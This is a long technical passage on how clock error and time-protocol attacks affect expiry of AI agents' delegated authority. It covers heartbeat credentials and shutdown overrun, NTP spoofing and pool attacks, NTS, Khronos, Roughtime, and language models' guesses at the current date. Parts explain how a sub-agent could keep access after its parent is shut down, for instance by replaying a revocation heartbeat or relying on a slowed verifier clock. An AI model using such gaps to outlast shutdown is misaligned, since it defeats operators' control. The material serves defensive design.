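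The bank can't detect this by checking the date more carefully, because the message is identical to one the harness might really have signed at 16:30. An order number shared by both requests would reveal the duplicate, but that is a check on the payment, not the time.

Grants have the same weakness. Suppose a grantor's clock is an hour fast and the grantor wants to give an agent five minutes of authority starting at 16:30. The token will run from 17:30 to 17:35. A bank with a correct clock refuses it at first and accepts it an hour later, when nobody expects the agent to be spending. If the token has an end time but no start time, it works immediately and lasts for 65 minutes. Correcting the grantor's clock doesn't fix this token, because the times are already signed into it. The grantor has to withdraw the token or replace the signing key.

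Verifiers can refuse messages that appear to come from the future. One check in Microsoft's *Controlling for Clock Skew* rejects a message if its creation time is later than the local time plus the allowed skew. Sirraya Labs' draft has a separate "FUTURE" state for such messages, with a default allowance of five seconds. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, doesn't specify what to do with a token whose issue time is slightly in the future, according to *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a proposal to its maintainers.

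Rejecting requests dated in the future prevents early use and may lead someone to notice that a clock is wrong. It doesn't stop an attacker who intercepts a request and delivers it once its date is no longer in the future. The verifier could instead send a random number for the sender to include in the signed request, but this requires at least one extra message.

Abadi and Needham draw from these problems the general rule that clocks must differ by much less than the maximum age of an acceptable message. They add that the system's security also depends on whatever keeps the clocks correct on every machine involved.

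### Credentials that need a heartbeat

That rule is hard to meet when messages stay valid for only 30 seconds, as they do in Deochake's protocol, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. A *heartbeat* is a message sent at regular intervals to show that the grantor still stands behind the grant. In this protocol the grantor is a parent agent and the holder is one of its sub-agents. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the tests mostly use a maximum age of 30 seconds. With these settings the protocol works as follows:

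1. **Heartbeat.** The parent divides the current time by ten seconds and rounds down, which gives the number of the current ten-second period. It combines this number with its public key, signs the result and sends it to its sub-agents. The message is 168 bytes long.
2. **Proof.** When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, and sends both with its credential.
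3. **Freshness check.** The verifier works out the current period from its own clock and subtracts the period number in the heartbeat. If the difference is more than three, it refuses the request.
4. **Signature checks.** The verifier checks the parent's signature on the heartbeat, confirms that the credential belongs to a sub-agent of that parent, and checks the sub-agent's own signature.

The parent can end the authority of all its sub-agents just by stopping its heartbeats. The full check took 0.16 milliseconds in Deochake's faster implementation, and the protocol added 0.71% to the running time of real agents, so there is little reason to check only once per session.

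The longest possible overrun follows from the freshness check. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 16:00:00 and the operator shuts it down immediately afterwards. The verifier accepts that heartbeat during the period that began at 16:00:00 and during the next three, so until 16:00:40. Had the operator waited until 16:00:09, the overrun would have been 31 seconds. If the verifier's clock is behind the parent's, it reaches 16:00:40 later by the amount of the skew. Hence

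overrun ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + skew

which is 40 seconds plus the skew. Without skew, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

Lost heartbeats cause false expiry. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents and 10% of heartbeats lost, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. With a maximum age of 10 seconds instead of 30, they wrongly refused 1.11%. Deochake suggests that the parent could also sign heartbeats for a few periods in advance, and signing three in advance cut wrongful refusals to 0.01%. Advance heartbeats also lengthen the overrun, though the basic formula doesn't account for this. A sub-agent holding three of them could continue for 70 seconds after a shutdown, unless the operator could reach the verifiers and replace the parent's key.

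Deochake tested the protocol on five worker agents that were making continuous tool calls when the operator shut down their parent. With heartbeats required, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20-second bound given by the test's settings. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds the test ran. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so they would have made about 14,000 calls before the one-hour tokens expired. Comparing 48 with 175 therefore greatly understates the benefit of heartbeats.

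The bound starts when the parent stops. A heartbeat proves that a program with the right key is still running, but that program may keep sending heartbeats while the responsible manager is on leave or hasn't noticed a problem.

### When the verifier's clock is wrong

Deochake also set the verifier's clock behind the parent's and measured how long a sub-agent kept access after the parent stopped.

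| Verifier's clock behind by | Measured overrun | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| 5 s | 40 s | 45 s |
| 10 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| 20 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| 30 s | 70 s | 70 s |
| 45 s | 80 s | 85 s |

The measurements are all multiples of ten, so the test probably advanced in ten-second steps. That would explain why the second and last rows fall below the bound. The last row still fits the formula, although Deochake treats a lag of more than 30 seconds as the point where the guarantee breaks down. The overrun grows by one second for each second of lag. A verifier whose clock was an hour behind would accept a stopped parent's last heartbeat for up to an hour and 40 seconds, which is slightly worse than an ordinary one-hour token.

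If the verifier's clock is ahead, heartbeats look older than they are, so the overrun shrinks and false expiry becomes more likely. Deochake reports that the overrun fell to zero with the clock 30 seconds ahead, although the printed algorithm would still allow up to ten seconds. With the clock 40 seconds ahead, the verifier refuses even a heartbeat that the parent has just sent, and every sub-agent loses access. Somebody will notice that quickly, but a clock that is behind may go unnoticed for longer, because sub-agents that should have access still have it and the extra access appears only after a shutdown.

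Deochake argues that this asymmetry is favourable, because corrections from network time usually move clocks forward and so are more likely to cause false expiry than overrun. Deochake gives no evidence for this. A correction moves a slow clock forward and a fast clock back, so corrections usually move clocks forward only if clocks usually run slow. Raffo tested four routers, found drift of up to about a second a day, and attributed most of it to poorly calibrated quartz, which can make a clock fast as easily as slow.

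The conclusion would not follow even if the claim were true. A clock that needs a forward correction is behind, and until it is corrected, the verifier accepts heartbeats for too long. After the correction, the verifier checks them correctly. Frequent forward jumps, such as those of virtual machines resuming from a saved state, would therefore suggest that overrun is the more common error.

The printed algorithm also accepts heartbeats dated in the future, because its freshness check refuses only those that are too old. A future date gives a negative difference, which is less than three. If the parent's clock is ten minutes fast, its last heartbeat will still be accepted for ten minutes and 40 seconds after a shutdown. According to the text, however, the tests rejected future heartbeats. Deochake ran the correctness tests on a Python version, where the subtraction would give an ordinary negative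 number. That program must therefore have included a comparison that the printed algorithm lacks.

Implementing the algorithm as printed could create a worse problem, in which a sub-agent uses its parent's revocation message to keep the authority that message was meant to end. The protocol allows a parent to announce its own revocation with a special heartbeat whose period number is the largest that fits in 64 bits. That period is always in the future, so the heartbeat never becomes too old. If the parent signs this message like any other heartbeat, a sub-agent could attach it to its requests and pass the freshness check indefinitely.

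The remedy is to refuse any heartbeat whose period is later than the current one, perhaps with an allowance of one period for skew. This check also makes it easier to notice when a verifier's clock is slow. If the clock is 20 seconds behind, the newest heartbeats appear to come from the future, and sub-agents that present them lose access while their parent is still running. The check doesn't shorten the overrun, because a sub-agent can keep its last heartbeat and use it once the verifier's clock has caught up.

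### Sub-agents and several verifiers

If the purchasing agent has authority until 17:00:00 and gives a sub-agent a token that expires at 17:30:00, it has extended its own grant. A delegated token must therefore expire no later than the authority it derives from. The verifier can check this without a clock by comparing the two expiry times, but it has to see both. Bucci stresses that limits set at the top of a chain do not carry down automatically and that systems must enforce them at each link. In Nelson's draft, a sub-agent's authorisation identifies the parent's authorisation, and the verifier checks that the sub-agent's scope lies within the parent's.

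Sirraya Labs' draft says that a child must not outlive its parent, but its formula only requires the child's lease to be no longer than the parent's, which does not guarantee this. Suppose both have 60-minute leases with no grace period. If the parent last renews at 16:00 and the child renews at 16:59, the parent's authority ends at 17:00 but the child's lasts until 17:59. The draft also requires the parent to be active when the child renews, but the parent is still active at 16:59. The draft recommends that verifiers check the parent again when the child makes a request, which would prevent the child from using its authority after the parent's ends.

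Deochake's protocol has a similar requirement. The printed algorithm checks only the heartbeat of the immediate parent. If verifiers checked nothing else, a coordinating agent that was still running could keep its workers' credentials valid after the operator had stopped the top agent. But Deochake says elsewhere that the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the chain, which implies a check at every level. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off all the others within 16 seconds, against a bound of 20, and the lowest level took no longer than the rest. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, against a bound of 8, which Deochake counts as a pass.

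Sub-agents often deal with several services, each with its own clock and tolerance. Suppose three sub-agents of the purchasing agent hold tokens that end at 17:00:00:

| Service | Clock | Tolerance | Accepts the token until (true time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 1 minute fast | none | 16:59:00 |
| Bank | correct | none | 17:00:00 |
| Supplier | 2 minutes slow | 1 minute | 17:03:00 |

The authority doesn't fully end until 17:03:00, when the last service stops accepting it. The overrun is the largest sum of clock lag and tolerance at any one service. If every service has the same tolerance, the overrun depends on the clock that is furthest behind. Adding a service can lengthen the overrun but can't shorten it.

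The courier has the fastest clock and refuses bookings after 16:59:00, so a purchase that needs all three services can't be completed after that time. Between 17:00:00 and 17:03:00, a sub-agent can still order goods from the supplier that no other sub-agent can pay for or have delivered. The grantor can avoid this by issuing a separate token for each service, expiring at 16:57:00 for the supplier and 17:00:00 for the bank, as long as it knows how far each service's clock is from the true time.

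## How machines get the time over a network, and how it can be falsified

The courier, the bank, the supplier and the computer that runs the agent would normally correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A machine that needs the time, called the client, sends a short message to a time server and uses the reply to estimate how wrong its own clock is. An attacker who can distort that estimate can move a verifier's clock and so change when a grant ends.

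### One exchange

An exchange produces four timestamps, which Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, in *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (2016), define as follows:

- T1 is the client's clock when it sends the request.
- T2 is the server's clock when the request arrives.
- T3 is the server's clock when it sends the reply.
- T4 is the client's clock when the reply arrives.

From these the client calculates a delay δ (delta) and a correction θ (theta):

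δ = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

θ = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

The delay is the time the two messages spent in the network, which is the client's total wait minus the time the server took to answer. The correction, θ, is how far the server's clock is ahead of the client's. NTP calls θ the offset, but θ is the amount the client must add to its clock, so it has the opposite sign to the offset defined earlier (reading minus truth).

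Suppose the agent's machine is two seconds slow, the server is exactly right, each message takes 40 milliseconds and the server needs 10 milliseconds to answer:

| Timestamp | Reading |
|---|---|
| T1 | 16:58:30.000 |
| T2 | 16:58:32.040 |
| T3 | 16:58:32.050 |
| T4 | 16:58:30.090 |

The delay is 0.090 − 0.010 = 0.080 seconds. The correction is ½ × (2.040 + 1.960) = 2.000 seconds, which is right.

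### When one direction is slower

The calculation came out right because both messages took equally long. Let g be the true gap between the clocks, a the time the request takes and b the time the reply takes. Then T2 − T1 = g + a and T3 − T4 = g − b, so

θ = g + (a − b)/2

The client has two measurements and three unknowns. It can work out the total delay, a + b, but not how that delay divides between the two directions, so NTP assumes an even split.

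If the request takes 10 milliseconds and the reply 70, the client records the same T1, T4 and total delay of 80 milliseconds. But T2 and T3 are each 30 milliseconds earlier, so the correction comes to 1.970 seconds and leaves the clock 30 milliseconds slow. The client cannot detect this error from the four timestamps. The error is largest when the entire delay falls in one direction, where it equals half the round trip, here 40 milliseconds.

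On ordinary connections, the error is small. *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025), a notice from NIST, the US standards institute, puts the typical uncertainty of time sent over the public internet at about a millisecond and attributes it to uneven and fluctuating delays.

An attacker who controls part of the route can also make the delays unequal on purpose. Holding up the replies leaves the client's clock slow and causes overrun, while holding up the requests leaves it fast and causes false expiry. The specification of Network Time Security, an authenticated form of NTP, discusses this attack. It is published by the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards). The attacker doesn't alter the messages, so cryptography offers no feasible defence. Clients limit the damage by rejecting a server if the whole round trip, back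 to the reference clock, is too long. The standard limit is one second, which caps the error at half a second, although some software allows more.

Half a second hardly matters to a one-hour grant, but it is ten times the 50-millisecond error bound assumed earlier for the purchasing agent. An error bound based on a clock's normal performance therefore doesn't cover the errors a hostile network can cause.

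### Where the servers come from

Time servers form a hierarchy, with reference clocks such as atomic clocks and GPS receivers at the top. Servers attached to these clocks are stratum 1, servers that take their time from stratum 1 are stratum 2, and so on. A client usually consults several servers and discards those that disagree with the majority. According to Malhotra and colleagues, a client exchanges between eight and several hundred messages before it adjusts its clock.

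Consulting several servers, so that the good ones outvote the bad, works well against the many servers that are wrong by accident. When Malhotra and colleagues scanned the internet in April 2015, about 10 million addresses answered as time servers, and 1.7 million of those were wrong by ten seconds or more. They thought most of these servers probably harmed no machines but themselves. But a client is protected only if it consults several servers, and one version of Apple's desktop system at the time was set up by default to use only one.

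Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cloudflare run their own time services. SIDN Labs, the research group of the Dutch domain registry, measured the large providers in a study called *BigTime*. *BigTime* (2026) found them accurate, except for three Microsoft servers that were off by up to 50 milliseconds for several hours. An earlier version, *BigTime* (2025), found that one Microsoft server answered half of the study's roughly 9,000 measurement points, so many machines in different places depended on the same clock.

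By default, most Linux systems use the NTP Pool, a directory of time servers run by volunteers. A client that looks up the pool's name receives the addresses of a few of these servers. *On Borrowed Time* (Beverly and Rye, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 90 million of 126 million lookups for time servers were for the pool. An agent's harness on a Linux machine probably gets the time from these volunteers' servers, unless the owner or the cloud provider has chosen another source.

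### Altered and blocked traffic

Ordinary NTP messages carry no proof of who sent them. NTP has had optional authentication for years, but Malhotra and colleagues found that people rarely used it, partly because an administrator had to install a secret key by hand for each server. NIST, for example, sent out its keys once a year by post or fax.

Without authentication, an attacker on the route between a client and its servers can replace the time in the replies. Malhotra and colleagues showed that such an attacker could move a client's clock by hours or years, most easily just after the client starts up. They also showed that an attacker elsewhere on the network could move the clock by interfering with how the client reassembles messages that arrive in pieces, but few servers were vulnerable to this attack.

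An attacker can revive expired authority by setting a clock back, or end valid authority by setting it forward. The shift needed depends on the target. Malhotra and colleagues estimate minutes for Kerberos and for services that check timestamps on requests, hours for Bitcoin, days for internet routing security, and years for website certificates. An agent's one-hour token belongs near the short end of that range. The heartbeat credentials described earlier are even more sensitive, since a verifier whose clock is only 40 seconds fast refuses every sub-agent.

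A start time in the token makes it harder to revive after it expires. Suppose the purchasing agent's token runs from 16:00:00 to 17:00:00, and an attacker wants the bank to accept it at 17:30. The bank's clock has to read between 16:00 and 17:00, so it must be between 30 and 90 minutes slow. If the attacker sets it back a whole day, the bank refuses the token as not yet valid. If the token had no start time, setting the clock back by any amount over 30 minutes would revive it.

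An attacker who moves a clock forward and then back can do things that neither move allows alone. Malhotra and colleagues describe this attack on the system that protects internet routing. Its users record the number of the latest official file list so that nobody can pass them an old one. An attacker can move the clock forward so that this record expires, then move the clock back and supply an outdated list. The replay caches from the previous section look vulnerable in the same way. A jump forward would make every stored timestamp look old enough to delete, and after a jump back the server could accept a payment request it had already processed.

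Blocking the traffic stops clocks from updating. Malhotra and colleagues found that one machine could do this to most NTP clients on the internet by sending each a few forged messages that appeared to be a server's request to stop asking for the time. The makers of the main NTP program fixed this flaw in 2015, though a version of the attack that required more traffic remained possible.

If an attacker blocks a machine's time servers, its clock keeps running without correction. Any existing error stays about the same, since drift is too slow to matter to a one-hour grant. The attack is therefore more dangerous when the clock is already wrong. A virtual machine that resumes from a saved state with its clock an hour slow would normally correct it within minutes. If an attacker blocks its time servers, the clock stays an hour slow, and the machine keeps accepting tokens for an hour after they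 expire.

### Network Time Security

Network Time Security (NTS) is the standard defense against forged replies. The client first contacts a key server over an encrypted connection and checks its certificate, as a browser does with a website. The two sides agree on secret keys, and the client receives encrypted tokens called cookies. The client includes a cookie in each later time request, and the time server authenticates its reply with the agreed key. An attacker without the key can't alter the time in the reply undetected.

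NTS also helps against an attacker who diverts the client to another server, because that server would need a valid certificate for the right name. NTS doesn't protect against delay, and an attacker on the route can still drop every message. The client's clock then goes uncorrected, but the client can tell that replies have stopped.

If the secure connection fails, some client software might fall back to plain NTP, which removes the protection. An attacker can make the connection fail at will, so the IETF's specification says that a client should not fall back unless the user explicitly chooses to. A verifier that checks agents' grants is better off losing contact with its time server than accepting forged time, as long as its operators notice the loss.

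Authentication proves who sent the time, but not that the time is right or that it arrived promptly. RDEM Systems, a private operator of time servers, points out in *Must NTS be proven end to end?* (2026) that an authenticated server also gets its time from another source, and that a client usually can't find out how well the server protects that link. A server might authenticate every reply and still take its own time from an unprotected source.

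### The start-up circle

NTS depends on certificates that are valid only between a start date and an end date. A machine that has just started up without the date can't check whether the key server's certificate is still valid, but it has to do that before it can use NTS to get the time.

An attacker can exploit this only with the private key of an expired certificate, which might have leaked years ago. If the client's clock reads a date when that certificate was valid, the client accepts it and then accepts authenticated but false time from the attacker. The IETF says there is no perfect solution and lists partial ones:

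- If trusted software has already set the clock, the client should check certificate dates strictly.
- An administrator can require strict checks always, which suits machines whose clocks run on a battery while they are off.
- The client can save the time to disk at intervals and refuse any certificate that expired before the last saved time.
- The client should check that the time it receives falls within the validity period of the certificate that vouched for it.
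- The client can consult several servers, so that one leaked key isn't enough.

The saved time only limits how far back the clock can go. If a machine last saved the time in March and starts up in December, a certificate that expired in June still passes. Agents often run on virtual machines created from an old image, and the saved time may then be as old as the image.

### How many servers offer it

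The IETF published NTS in 2020, but few public servers offer it. *BigTime* found in 2026 that Cloudflare was the only large provider offering it. RDEM Systems' *Time servers in Europe* (2026) counted 217 NTS servers among 3,162 European time sources on 25 October 2026, or about 7%. It found none in 18 of the 40 countries it covered. In an August test, RDEM Systems found ten servers that completed the key exchange but did not deliver the protection they had announced.

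These are counts of servers, and the number of clients that use NTS could be higher or lower than one would infer from them. NTS support in the original NTP program was also unfinished in January 2026, when the Network Time Foundation, which maintains the program, was still looking for money to complete it (Barry, 2026, *NTF Accomplishments July*).

The volunteer pool is harder to authenticate, because thousands of strangers can't all hold a certificate for the pool's name. An experimental pool with a different key exchange had about 20 servers in July 2026, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). The ordinary pool listed more than 3,400 IPv4 addresses a year earlier. According to the same minutes, NTPv5, the next version of NTP, was still a draft, and the working group hoped to begin its final review before the end of the year.

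### Redirected lookups

A client finds its time servers through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. In *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time*, Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020) attacked this step by planting false addresses in the memory of a DNS resolver, the machine that looks up names for clients. A client that asked for the time pool's address then received the address of the attackers' server.

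Majority voting doesn't help when every address is false, because all the answers agree and the client has no honest server to compare them with. The attackers didn't need to be on the client's route, and they could reach clients that were already running as well as those just starting up. Jeitner and colleagues tested the method on domains they had set up. The attack can move a clock in either direction, so it can make expired authority look valid or valid authority look expired. If the client is redirected to a server that never answers, its clock stays uncorrected.

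DNSSEC, a system that signs DNS answers, would prevent the redirection. But in 2020, Jeitner and colleagues found only one time service with a signed name (Cloudflare's), and only 19% to 29% of clients, depending on the region, checked such signatures. DNSSEC also brings back the start-up circle, because its signatures expire. Malhotra and colleagues note that moving a strict resolver's clock forward makes every signature look out of date, so its clients cannot reach any signed domain.

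### Dishonest servers in the pool

Anybody can offer a server to the NTP Pool, so an attacker may not need to interfere with traffic. In *A Devil of a Time* (2021), Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira studied what dishonest servers could do.

Perry and colleagues first considered an attacker who takes over servers already in the pool. Only about a tenth of the pool's servers were stratum 1, and the rest took their time from other servers, so an error near the top of the hierarchy spreads downwards. They concluded that a few tens of well-placed servers, out of thousands in Europe and hundreds in the United States, could shift many clients across the region by hours. The pool tests its servers about every 12 minutes and removes any whose time is wrong. This catches servers that merely pass on the error, but clients may keep using a removed server for tens of minutes or even hours. A server that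 the attacker controls directly can send the right time to the pool's monitor and the wrong time to clients.

It was easier to add new servers. The pool distributes clients according to how much traffic each volunteer says a server can handle, and Perry and colleagues could raise a server's share to about a thousand times the default. Hundreds of thousands of clients an hour then tried to get the time from it. The researchers gave false time only to their own test machines and the correct time to everyone else. This route has no built-in limit of hours, so an attacker could move clocks by days, weeks or months, enough to make an expired 30-day grant or one-hour token appear valid again.

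Such a shift takes time, because the client limits each step. In a widely used version of the NTP program from 2020, a malicious server could move the clock by 16 minutes every five minutes. Setting the bank's clock back an hour would take about 20 minutes. The attacker could also set it back five minutes every five minutes, so that it never reached 17:00:00 and the purchasing agent's token never expired. This nearly freezes the clock, and someone who glanced at it once would see nothing odd.

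Beverly and Rye collected data on the pool from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that the problem persists. Only 19.7% of active servers were fully independent of the others. The rest shared an owner or a network with other servers, or were several addresses for the same machine. They estimated that ten or fewer malicious servers could capture most of the pool's traffic in 90% of countries, though this is not a report of an actual attack. NTS does not protect against malicious servers, because they can authenticate a false time as easily as a true one.

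### Comparing many servers

A client could make such attacks harder by consulting more servers and choosing them at random. This is the idea behind Chronos, which the IETF published under the name Khronos. Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, describe it as a watchdog that runs beside ordinary NTP. With the recommended settings it works like this:

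1. The client collects a list of about 500 servers from around the world.
2. At each check it picks 15 of them at random and asks each for the time.
3. It discards the five lowest answers and the five highest.
4. If the remaining five lie within 50 milliseconds of each other, and their average is close enough to what the client expected, it accepts the average. Otherwise it picks another 15.
5. After three failed attempts it asks every server on the list, again discards the lowest and highest thirds, and averages the rest.
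6. If the result differs from the clock by more than 30 milliseconds, it corrects the clock and alerts the user.

An attacker needs at least ten of the 15 servers drawn to control the five middle answers. If the attacker holds a seventh of a list of 500, the chance of getting ten or more in any one draw is about one in 300,000. Rozen-Schiff and colleagues estimate that such an attacker would need more than 20 years to move the clock by over 100 milliseconds.

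That estimate depends on the assumption that the attacker holds a seventh of the client's list. But the client fills its list from the same pool that Perry and colleagues and Beverly and Rye studied. If a few servers can attract most of a region's traffic, they may also take up far more than a seventh of a client's list. Khronos makes this harder by looking for servers worldwide. Still, Perry and colleagues (some of whom also designed Khronos) warn that without care the method may offer no meaningful security. They propose changing how the pool assigns servers.

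The list also comes from DNS. Jeitner and colleagues found the original Chronos easier to attack than plain NTP because it looked up new servers every hour, which gave an attacker many chances to plant a false address. The published version rebuilds its list every two weeks, which leaves fewer chances, but a false address that gets onto the list may stay there that long.

Khronos partly protects against delays, because an attacker has to slow the traffic to most of the chosen servers and can't know in advance which they will be. It is described in an informational document and is not an IETF standard.

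### Roughtime

Khronos rejects suspicious answers but gives the client no evidence to show anyone else. In Roughtime (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), servers sign their answers in a way that lets a client prove that two answers contradict each other. The client sends a random number, and the server returns a signed time and a radius in seconds. The server guarantees that the true time is within that radius of the stated time. The signature covers the random number, so the server can't have prepared the answer before the request.

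The client then asks a second server, but this time it calculates the "random" number from the first server's answer and some fresh random data. The second answer therefore must have come after the first. A third server follows in the same way. For any two answers, the earliest time allowed by the first must not be later than the latest time allowed by the second:

time₁ − radius₁ ≤ time₂ + radius₂

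Suppose the true time is 17:00:30 and both servers give a radius of three seconds. An honest server answers 17:00:30, and then a dishonest one answers 16:50:00. The check compares 17:00:27 with 16:50:03 and fails, since time can't have run backwards. If the dishonest server had answered first, the check would have compared 16:49:57 with 17:00:33 and passed, because ten minutes might have gone by between the answers. So the client goes through the list of servers twice, in the same order, so that each one answers both before and after every other.

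When a check fails, the client can send the chain of signed answers to whoever maintains the list of trusted servers. Anyone can verify from the chain that at least one server gave a wrong time, but the chain doesn't show which one. Ladd and Dansarie leave the procedure for removing a server to others, though they suggest that a panel of people could review the reports. If all the chosen servers give consistent wrong times, the check passes and the client has nothing to report.

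Roughtime avoids the start-up circle. The client stores each server's long-term public key, which has no expiry date. The server signs its answers with a temporary key that has a start and an end date, but the client compares those dates with the time in the answer, not with its own clock. So a machine with no information about the date can get a rough time from Roughtime, use it to check a certificate, and then switch to NTS for a more accurate time. The stored keys have to be right, and anyone who steals a temporary key can use it indefinitely to sign false times that fall within its validity period, which is another reason to ask several servers.

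A rough time is enough to limit the damage from most attacks on a grant. After a Roughtime reading, the uncertainty grows with the clock's drift, as with TrueTime. A clock accurate to 50 ppm gains or loses at most 4.3 seconds in a day. If the server's radius is three seconds, then even a day after the reading the client can add the time elapsed on its own clock to the reading and reject any NTP answer that differs from the result by more than about 7.3 seconds, plus a little for network delay. An attacker who falsifies NTP answers could then extend the purchasing agent's authority by seconds instead of hours.

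An attacker can still block Roughtime or delay its answers. If a correct answer arrives a minute after the server signed it, the time it gives is a minute behind. The client should therefore measure the wait on its monotonic clock and discard slow answers.

The IETF's steering group approved the protocol as an experiment, not a standard, in March 2026, according to the IESG's *Document Action* (2026). It was still waiting for publication in July. The July minutes also report that programs struggled to work together because they followed different drafts.

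### Clocks in protected hardware

An organisation can avoid the public network by buying its own reference clock. Google's GPS receivers and atomic clocks, described earlier, are an example. Rozen-Schiff and colleagues say that Khronos isn't meant for sites with such equipment. A bank could reasonably install the same kind of clock for its payment system. Internet messages can't change the clock's time, but a nearby transmitter can imitate the GPS signal, and the computers in the building still need a protected connection to the receiver.

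Few people who run an agent on a laptop will do this. A laptop's battery-backed clock keeps the date while the machine is off, which helps with the start-up circle, but the agent may have the rights to reset the clock.

Many computers also contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with its own counter of milliseconds. Software can move this counter forward but not back, unless it wipes the chip, and the chip can sign a reading for someone else to check. This protects against revival by an agent or intruder that controls the rest of the machine. But the counter stops when the chip loses power. If someone matches it to UTC at noon and then switches the machine off for three hours, the counter will be three hours behind when the machine restarts. It can therefore show that at least a certain amount of time has passed, but it can't supply the current date.

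### When the source itself fails

Reference clocks also fail without an attack. On 6 December 2025, the atomic clock behind all the internet time servers at NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, failed and jumped by about −10 milliseconds. Sherman's notice to users, *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (2025), reports that one server detected the jump and stopped giving out the time. Another had shut down for unexplained reasons. The rest kept giving out the wrong time because the error was too small to trigger their automatic health check. One of them was the authenticated NTP server, so its users received authenticated time that was wrong by about 10 milliseconds.

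A long power cut two weeks later disrupted NIST's other main site, in Boulder, Colorado. On 19 December, staff announced that the site's atomic time scale had failed and that they would try to switch off its servers, according to a copy of the notice posted as *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power*. A backup generator then failed after two days of continuous use, and the laboratory had no mains or generator power for about two hours, but batteries kept the clocks running. Staff left the servers on once they could see that the signal was off by no more than about five microseconds. NIST's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) confirmed that figure and concluded that internet users had not been affected, because their connections add about 200 times as much error.

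Neither incident would have mattered to the purchasing agent, whose authority might have lasted an extra hundredth of a second. Malhotra and colleagues describe a far worse failure in November 2012, when two stratum 1 servers at the US Naval Observatory sent out times about 12 years in the past, causing outages in login servers, office telephone exchanges and routers. On a machine that followed them, a login token with a recent start date would have seemed not yet valid, while a credential from 2000 with no start date could have worked again. Consulting several servers would not have protected a client that used those two and one other, because the two wrong servers agreed and formed the majority.

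## What a language model takes the current date to be

An agent can have the year wrong even when its machine's clock is right. If nothing in the language model's input gives the date, the model guesses it from its training, and the guess is usually too early.

### A clock that has stopped

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the vast majority of providers don't change a model's weights after its release. Unchanged weights imply the same date two years later as on the first day of use. Treated as a clock, that date loses one second every second, a drift of 1,000,000 ppm, and corrections from the network don't change it.

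The true date therefore has to come with each request. Many open models come with a *chat template*, code that arranges instructions and messages into the text the model reads. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the templates of six such models. All six put a date in the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the input, and five read it from the clock of the computer that formats the request. Companies that run models on their own servers may also add a date that the user doesn't see. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 could give the day's date even when the system message was left empty.

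This arrangement can fail without anybody noticing. The sixth template, for Meta's Llama 3.1, prints 26 July 2024 unless the calling software passes it another date. Zahran and colleagues found the same fallback date in the logs of a public leaderboard that had tested a Llama model on 27 September 2024. The templates for IBM's and Mistral's models put the date in a default system message, so developers who write their own system message, as most agent developers do, remove the date.

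Even a correct template wouldn't be enough for the purchasing agent, whose authority ends at 17:00:00 UTC. All six templates print a day without a time or time zone, so the text is the same at 16:58 and 17:01. If the computer is set to Tokyo time, the text at 16:58 UTC already shows the next day's date, and the model could treat its authority as having ended the day before.

### The guess without a date

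*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University, 2026) uses two tasks to test what year a model assumes it is when its input doesn't give the current year. In the first, which relies on verb tense, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" put 1960 in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" put it in the present or future. They repeated this for other years. The year implied by the model's grammar was the first one for which the present and future forms were more likely than the past forms. The second task asks for the current year directly, in ten different wordings.

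The tense task was run on 13 base models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. (A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions.) The implied year differed from the end of the model's training data by 0.85 years on average, or about 10 months. An older method, which compares how well a model predicts documents from different months, was off by 2.71 years. Eight models implied a year before their data ended, four implied the right year, and one implied a later year.

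The reason seems to be that a model's guess follows its training text. People writing in 2023 could not look back on 2024, so their text rarely pairs 2024 with the past tense. van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year occurs with each tense in the training data of OLMo2, a family of models whose developer publishes that data. OLMo2 is trained in two stages on different text. The counts implied 2017 or 2020 for the first stage, depending on the counting method, and 2023 or 2024 for the second. The models' implied year also moved later, from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024.

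A model's answer to a direct question about the year comes from fine-tuning, a later part of training that uses example conversations. OLMo2's base models gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016 and varied with the wording of the question. After fine-tuning, they answered 2023 to every wording. Their main training data ended in 2023, which was also the most common year in the conversations. When the researchers moved every year in the conversations forward by 200, the model answered 2223.

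A model can't reliably work out the year from what it learned in training. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked four OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The two base models gave the answer that was current when their training data ended in only 4% of cases, and an answer that had been correct earlier in 81%. The two fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the time and were up to date by that standard in 25% of cases.

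### Why the true date is later

Even a perfect estimate of when the training data ended would be too early as an estimate of today's date, because the developer still has to finish training the model, test it and release it, and people then use it for months or years. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions that closed on or after 1 September 2026. That was 19 to 35 months after the models' stated cutoffs, the dates when their developers say their knowledge ends. The gap was about 20 months for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 to 24 months for GPT-5.5.

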